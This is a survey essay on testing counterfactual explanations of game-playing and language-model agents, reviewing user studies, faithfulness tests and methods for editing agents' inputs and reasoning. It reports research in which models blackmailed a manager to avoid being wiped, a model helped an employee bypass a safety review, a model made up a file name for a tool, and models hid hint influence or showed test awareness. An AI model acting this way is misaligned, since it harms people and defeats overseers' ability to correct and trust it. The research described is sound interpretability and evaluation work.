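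As in Ms Pacman, people gained little ability to choose between agents. One of the two GridWorld agents had learned to avoid destroying walls because this carried a larger penalty. Participants picked the right agent for a given aim 53 per cent of the time with RACCER and 59 per cent with the generator, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant.

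Gajcin also tested *semifactuals*, which show a changed situation in which the agent would still do the same thing. In a study of 90 people in three groups, two new methods for producing semifactuals did not significantly improve understanding compared with a method adapted from classifiers. Again, every group received some kind of explanation. Semifactuals might do better at exposing a flaw like the hidden ship. People shown one would learn directly that the agent would have made the same move even with the ship at the other end of the screen. Olson and colleagues' participants had to infer this from a ship that never moved.

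### Seeing what the kitchen used to look like

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested a different kind of generated picture. Their agents make coffee in a game world with strange recipes that may include lava. Each agent has a *world model*, a network that predicts how an action will change the world. Singh and colleagues add a second network that takes an action the agent should have taken and the situation that would have followed, and draws the situation that should have come before. This picture is the counterfactual state.

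Seventy people watched agents fail in four kitchens that Singh and colleagues had tampered with. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot. They identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

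| Change to the kitchen | With generated pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27 | 3 |
| Essential object moved | 86 | 33 |
| Essential object obstructed | 62 | 27 |
| Essential object removed | 84 | 42 |
| All four | 65 | 27 |

The gains are large, but people may have learned about the kitchen rather than the agent. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change to it would confuse the agent. The network that generated the pictures was trained on the same data, which showed only the unaltered kitchen, so its pictures would tend to show that kitchen regardless of what the agent was responding to. Participants could then find the answer by looking for the difference between the two pictures.

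Their answers were still true, because the tampering was the only change and it did make the agents fail. But an ordinary photograph of the intact kitchen might have worked just as well, and no group received one. Singh and colleagues also don't report testing whether the agents would take the right action when given the generated pictures.

An experiment that tampered with two objects, only one of which mattered to the agent, would separate the two possibilities. A picture of the intact kitchen would show both differences equally clearly, so people couldn't tell which one mattered, whereas a faithful counterfactual would restore only the object that did. The scenario with the non-essential object comes closest to this test, because people had to accept that the agent depended on something it didn't need. It was also by far the hardest scenario, and about three quarters of participants got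 it wrong even with the pictures.

### Confidence without accuracy

In Singh and colleagues' study, people who saw the generated pictures also reported more trust, although every agent they had watched had failed. The questions were about "the tool", which could mean either the agents or the error reports with the pictures. The extra trust was unwarranted if people were thinking of the agents, but reasonable if they were thinking of the reports.

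*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explains an agent's failure by finding a slightly different sequence of actions that would have prevented it. For a car crash on a simulated highway, it might show that the car should have slowed down two steps earlier. It runs each alternative in the simulator and keeps only those that avoid the crash, so its explanations are true in that sense.

Sixty people studied ten crashes. Half the participants saw ACTER's full explanations, and the other half saw only which action to change, not what to change it to. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations. The first group identified the right action in 42.6 per cent of cases and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0 per cent. The figures for the second group were 42.2 and 18.5 per cent. The full explanations made practically no difference to performance, but people who saw them were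 significantly more confident that they understood the agent.

The evidence for higher confidence is not strong. Gajcin and Dusparic compared eight ratings and found significant differences in four, including confidence, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Even if the explanations had made no difference, at least one of eight independent ratings would reach significance about a third of the time. Other researchers should still try to repeat the result, since a user who is confident without reason may rely on an agent in situations it can't handle.

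Comparing the studies shows how loosely people's opinions of an explanation track its benefits:

| Study | Comparison | What people got right | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | After and before seeing real frames | 47% and 63% | Everyone found the explanations useful |
| Huber and colleagues | CSE and no counterfactuals | 1.18 and 0.80 out of 3 | Satisfaction of 3.20 and 3.77 out of 5 |
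| Gajcin and Dusparic | Full explanation and action only | 42.6% and 42.2% | More confidence with the full explanation |
| Gajcin | RACCER and the generator | 76% and 71% | RACCER more useful, detailed and complete, but not more trustworthy |

In the first row, people praised explanations that hadn't helped them, and in the second, people who understood more were less satisfied. Some participants in Huber and colleagues' study complained about visual artefacts, which may explain their lower ratings. GANterfactual-RL, which helped people most, did not raise satisfaction either.

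The same problem affects other kinds of explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms Pacman agent was pursuing. None of the four explanation types was counterfactual. People answered correctly 53 per cent of the time with videos of similar moments from the agent's training, but 22.5 per cent of the time with saliency maps, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the agent's next action, more confident people were right less often.

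For saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for instance, eating dots received 37 of 100 votes, more than any other goal. The maps apparently led many people to the same false conclusion. If people had merely found the maps uninformative, their answers should have been spread more or less at random.

### A study that could detect false beliefs

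Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on their opinions of it. They suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, its overall goal, its next sub-goal, or the change that would make it act differently. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanations, and warn that strong false beliefs can leave people worse off than if they had no explanation.

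Gyevnar and Towers point out that when people are asked what would change the agent's action, the counterfactual explanation they were shown often contains the answer. Someone who has just seen a picture without a ghost can answer "remove the ghost" from memory. The question therefore has to be about a new state, and the researchers have to know the true answer from experiments on the agent.

Some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) explain the behaviour of simulated drivers by rerunning scenes with a car removed or made to act differently. A separate language model then rates the explanations and uses them to predict a driver's goal and next action. This is an easy way to check whether an explanation contains useful information,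 but it can't show whether people would notice that information or become too confident.

None of the studies of counterfactuals above deliberately gave people false explanations and checked whether they believed them. A suitable experiment could use a Pong agent that, according to tests in a simulator, follows the opponent's paddle and ignores the ball. Four groups would see the same original screens and actions, and three of them would also see counterfactuals:

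- *None*: no counterfactuals.
- *Verified*: the simulator lowers the opponent's paddle and changes nothing else, and the agent changes its action.
- *Adversarial*: the ball visibly moves and the agent changes its action, but the cause is a faint pattern elsewhere on the screen. Moving the ball alone has no effect.
- *Borrowed*: the ball visibly moves, in pictures made for another agent that does follow the ball. This agent doesn't change its action.

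The adversarial pictures would have perfect validity and the borrowed ones would have none, but both would suggest the same false reason. Participants would then predict the agent's moves on new screens. On ordinary screens, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height, so the true belief and the false one lead to the same prediction. On other screens, the ball would be above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle below it, so the two beliefs would lead to different predictions.

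To measure unwarranted trust, the researchers could let participants bet part of their payment on the agent in a match against the "lazy" opponent, which stands still after returning the ball and beat most of the ordinary Pong agents. Someone who thinks that the agent watches the ball has no reason to expect a defeat. The results might look like this, with all numbers invented:

| Group | Right on ordinary screens (%) | Right on separating screens (%) | Bet on the agent (%) |
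|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 45 | 50 |
| Verified | 85 | 80 | 20 |
| Adversarial | 85 | 20 | 70 |
| Borrowed | 85 | 20 | 70 |

A study with only ordinary screens would make all three kinds of counterfactual look equally helpful. The separating screens would show that two of them had taught people something false, and the bets would show that this false belief could cost them money. If the adversarial and borrowed groups instead did about as well as the group without counterfactuals, that would suggest people ignore pictures that don't fit the agent's behaviour, which would make false counterfactuals less dangerous.

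The experiment should cover several agents with different habits, including some that do follow the ball. Otherwise, participants might do well just by distrusting the obvious answer. The generator's settings should be the same for every agent. The groups would also need to be larger than in most of these studies. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group to detect a fairly large effect of 0.7 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would require about 85 per group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

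Finally, participants could try to change the agent's action themselves, which Gyevnar and Towers suggest as a way of measuring understanding. Someone who had wrongly concluded from the adversarial pictures that the agent follows the ball would move the ball on a new screen and see the agent act as before. The researchers could then ask for a second set of predictions to see whether a few minutes of experimenting had corrected the mistake.

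## Do counterfactual explanations work for language-model agents?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out what it writes, for example by sending an email or searching a database, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The state is everything the model reads, and an action is a passage of text or a call to a tool.

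Suppose a language-model agent handles refunds for a shop and refuses one because, it says, the parcel arrived 45 days ago. The obvious counterfactual state is the same refund request with "12 days" instead of "45 days". Making this edit doesn't require an image generator, and the agent could even suggest it.

It is harder than in a game to tell whether an edit changed the agent's action. The agent might refund half the price or ask for a photograph, so someone has to decide which responses count as granting the refund. The model also usually picks its words partly at random. If it grants the refund in 60 per cent of runs, two runs on the same unedited message will disagree 48 per cent of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence of whether a model's explanation is faithful. To show that an edit made a difference, researchers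 have to compare how often the agent grants the refund with and without it.

### Readable edits can still mislead

Browne and Swift argued that an explanation, unlike an adversarial example, changes features that mean something to people. Words mean something to people, so a readable edit to a text can't hide a faint pattern the way a redrawn screen can. But the agent may still respond to something other than the fact the edit was meant to change.

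*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named a and b. Renaming parameters doesn't affect what a program does, so, as in an adversarial example, an irrelevant change flipped the answer. But the edit also revealed that the model's decision depended on whether the names suggested a range. Other such names, like "upper" and "lower", triggered the same error, and neutral names like "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

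An option's position can affect an agent's choice as much as its content. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), three models shopped on a mock website that showed eight products in two rows of four, with the products' order, prices, ratings and labels varied at random. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1, choosing among eight identical products, would buy the one at the top left 37 per cent of the time and the one at the bottom right 4 per cent. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. An explanation such as "it would have bought the other stapler at a lower price" could therefore be false if the edit that lowered the price also moved the stapler up the page.

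The apparent source of a statement also affects how models respond to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment that presented a wrong claim, in identical wording, either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source shifted the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

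An edit may also make a scenario look more or less like a test. Even if an agent behaves better afterwards, it may not have believed that someone was testing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. When researchers edited prompts to look more realistic, signs of test awareness in the translations changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that the tool might have picked up a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, which would have changed in the same way.

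Careful experiments can separate some of these causes. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) labels twelve products with letters, starting from the top left in one version and from the bottom right in another. A model that chooses "A" in both versions is responding to the letter, while one that chooses the top-left product in both is responding to its position. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) edits only the last thing an agent observed, and only some of the edits change the correct action. For the refund agent, an irrelevant edit could change the order number instead of the delivery date. If changing the order number altered the decision about as often as changing the date, the date would not explain much.

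### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also propose the edit: "If the parcel had arrived 12 days ago, I would have granted the refund." This is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and it may be wrong.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such predictions on three small artificial datasets. Models used age and education to judge whether a person earns over $50,000, size and three room or floor counts to judge whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and four medical and personal details to judge whether a patient has heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected a model's answer to every case, so they could find the closest case with the opposite answer and compare it with the one the model proposed.

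Distance here is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. For example, houses have four features, and the number of bedrooms ranges from one to five. Adding one bedroom and changing nothing else is a change of a quarter of that range, so the distance is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The *excess distance* is how much further the proposed case is from the original than the closest case is.

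Seven models took part, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that changed their answer, but with a far larger edit than necessary. When they asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The results for o3, whose validity fell from 100 to about 40 per cent, show both problems:

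| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, any edit | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Excess distance, smallest edit requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Closest case found, any edit (%) | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest case found, smallest edit requested (%) | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

The excess distances cover only the counterfactuals that worked. When asked to make a house expensive enough, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46 per cent of cases. That counterfactual is valid and possible, but it explains almost nothing about why the model rated the original house as cheaper. It has the same weakness as a game generator that draws one stock picture for each action.

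The failures are more likely to come from the models not trying to predict their own behaviour than from randomness or poor arithmetic. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt at such prediction in 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, though telling the model to try raised its validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Randomness doesn't explain the failures, since 91 per cent of one model's failed income counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases when tested on that alone.

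These models are old by late 2026, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results with newer ones, though they asked for ordinary explanations rather than counterfactuals. They gave 18 models questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

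(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. An explanation can be useful without revealing where the answer flips. For instance, "High cholesterol raises the risk" helps to predict the direction of a change but not how much cholesterol it takes to flip the answer.

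Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

It is unclear whether models have special access to their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues infer that models do, based on the comparison with other models. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. The two learned to predict each model's behaviour equally well, so this experiment gave no sign of special access.

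### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

So far, a counterfactual has meant running the agent again on an edited input. A different question is what the agent would have done elsewhere, *given* what it actually did here. To answer it, some researchers treat the choice of each token as

token = the v with the largest λᵥ + Uᵥ

where λᵥ is the model's score for token v and Uᵥ is random noise. They infer which noise could have led to the observed token, keep it, and recompute the choice in the new situation.

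Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, show how this method goes wrong. In a text adventure, the agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Keeping the noise from the first scene makes "2" more likely in the second, so the method predicts that a cautious agent will behave recklessly.

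Their solution is to carry over the meaning of the action, in this case caution:

- Infer the noise behind the observed *meaning* rather than the observed token.
- Use this noise to predict the meaning of the action in the new scene.
- Divide the probability of each meaning among the actions that have it, in proportion to how likely the model was to choose them anyway.

Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step gives caution a probability of 0.9, the third step gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.36, 0.1 and 0.54.

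The researchers used the choice-based game only for illustration. In the main tests, small models continued biographies and Reddit comments. For the biographies, the researchers altered GPT-2-XL's internal activity to make it write about women instead of men. The most likely profession then changed in 40 per cent of cases with the token method and in 4 per cent with their own method. For the comments, they replaced the last token of the prompt. The most likely emotion then changed in 32 to 37 per cent of cases with the token method and in 2 to 5 per cent with their own. The improvement was smaller when another language model, rather than people, chose the categories.

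These figures show that the method keeps the chosen meaning constant, as intended, but not that its predictions about an agent are right. Keeping the profession constant could even hide that the model associates some jobs with men, which an explanation should reveal. Generating many biographies with and without the change and comparing the professions would be a better way to look for that bias.

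### Inserting thoughts the model would not have

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can edit this text too, but they may insert a sentence that the model would never have written at that point, even if the sentence is ordinary English. Such a sentence is the textual counterpart of an off-manifold screen.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where the model is an email assistant called Alex and learns that a manager, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Four models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "But is that ethical?" into reasoning that had led to blackmail, and let the model continue. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model or from a different run of the same model. Alternatively, they *resampled*, letting the model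 itself continue from that point several times and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning.

The outside sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The same happened in a second scenario, about whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues also checked the text just after each insertion (all figures in per cent):

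| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Same model, other run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The immediate difference in the blackmail scenario is modest, so most of the advantage must have emerged later in the reasoning. Differences in the wording of the resampled sentences may also account for part of the advantage. Still, a sentence that doesn't fit appears able to make a thought seem less important than it is, because the model continues its reasoning without using it. This is the opposite of the error in game images, where a faint pattern can make a screen seem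 more important than it is.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, then measured how much the outcome changed. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The stated wish to survive was therefore probably not the reason for the blackmail, although the researchers caution that the model's internal activity could still represent such a goal without its reasoning showing it.

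Some influences never appear in the model's written reasoning. When a prompt included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", models often moved towards B without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues took 40 pieces of such reasoning and gave the model increasingly long portions of each, without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so no single sentence accounted for the influence. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) look for such influences by keeping a response fixed and comparing the probability of each next token with and without a suggestion in the prompt. Because the text stays the same, chance differences between responses can't obscure the effect.

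### Does the stated reasoning mention what mattered?

Another test changes the input and checks whether the model's explanation mentions what changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this test to models that answer questions about photographs. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the test measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift. If explanations are faithful, they should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

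The test covered eight models and about 5,300 pairs of photographs from two datasets. When models answered first and explained afterwards, the average correlation between the size of the shift and whether they mentioned the object was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first and then answered, it was 0.20 and 0.13. Reasoning given before an answer is therefore not necessarily a better guide to what caused the answer than an explanation given afterwards, and even the higher correlations are weak.

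A simpler score counts a failure only when removing an object changes the answer and no explanation mentions that object. Nearly every model scored above 0.85, but this is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because a model also scores high if removing objects rarely changes its answers. If removals changed 6 per cent of answers and the explanations never mentioned the removed objects, the score would still be 0.94.

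The researchers also had the editor redraw 500 photographs without removing anything, a control that most studies of game images lack. They did this for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| | Answers changed by redrawing only (%) | Answers changed by removing an object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Reasoning first | 8.0 | 13.8 |

Removing an object clearly had an effect beyond that of redrawing the image. But when the model reasoned before answering, redrawing alone changed more than half as many answers as removal did. Some changes that look like responses to a missing backpack may therefore come from the image editor or from variation in the written reasoning. Tests of an agent that acts on screenshots would need the same redraw-only control.

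### Changing one element of an agent's run

The closest counterpart to moving one object in a game is editing one element of a prompt and running the agent many times. Karvonen and colleagues automated this in a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model finds surprising behaviour and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits. A second model then judges whether the results support the explanation. Most of the prompts came from ordinary conversations, but some involved agents. One model had helped an employee bypass a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another had made up a file name to give a tool because it was told to write only the tool call. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

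In their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moves by at most 15. They also filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a small rewording. This filtering makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but they can't be used to estimate how often language models are fragile in this way. The written explanations are less certain than the experiments, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete.

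The cause of an agent's behaviour may also lie many steps back in its run, and reading the transcript is a poor way to find it. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language models identify the decisive step only about 14 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Shah's method changes a step, runs the agent forward again many times and measures how the outcomes shift. Shah validated it only on artificial examples with known causes, where it found the right steps.

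Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about an agent's history needs such an experiment. The researcher should restore the agent's surroundings to the moment before the action, change only the history the agent reads, and let it continue. Suppose the refund agent paid a customer by mistake and now refuses everyone else. Deleting the mistake from its history would test whether reading about it causes the refusals. But the money would still be missing from the shop's account, so the edited history would contradict the database. To learn the full effect of the mistake, the researcher would have to restart from before the payment or correct both the history and the account.

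Restoring the agent's environment is also harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and compared the original run with one restarted from each saved copy. A fixed program chose the actions, so the two runs should have matched. They differed for 9 states when the tools' failure rate was 5 per cent, and for 20 when it was 20 per cent. The copies lacked the position in the random-number sequence that decided which tools would fail. Five restarts from the same copy always agreed with one another, so comparing restarts would not have revealed the error. Once the copies included that position, the restarted runs matched the originals for all 24 states.

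With the refund agent, a database search that succeeded in the original run might fail after the restart, and the edited history would then seem to have caused the resulting refusal. Continuing from the restored state with the *unedited* history would expose this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test used no language model, and its final results were the same despite differences along the way, so how often such faults change what a real agent does remains unmeasured.
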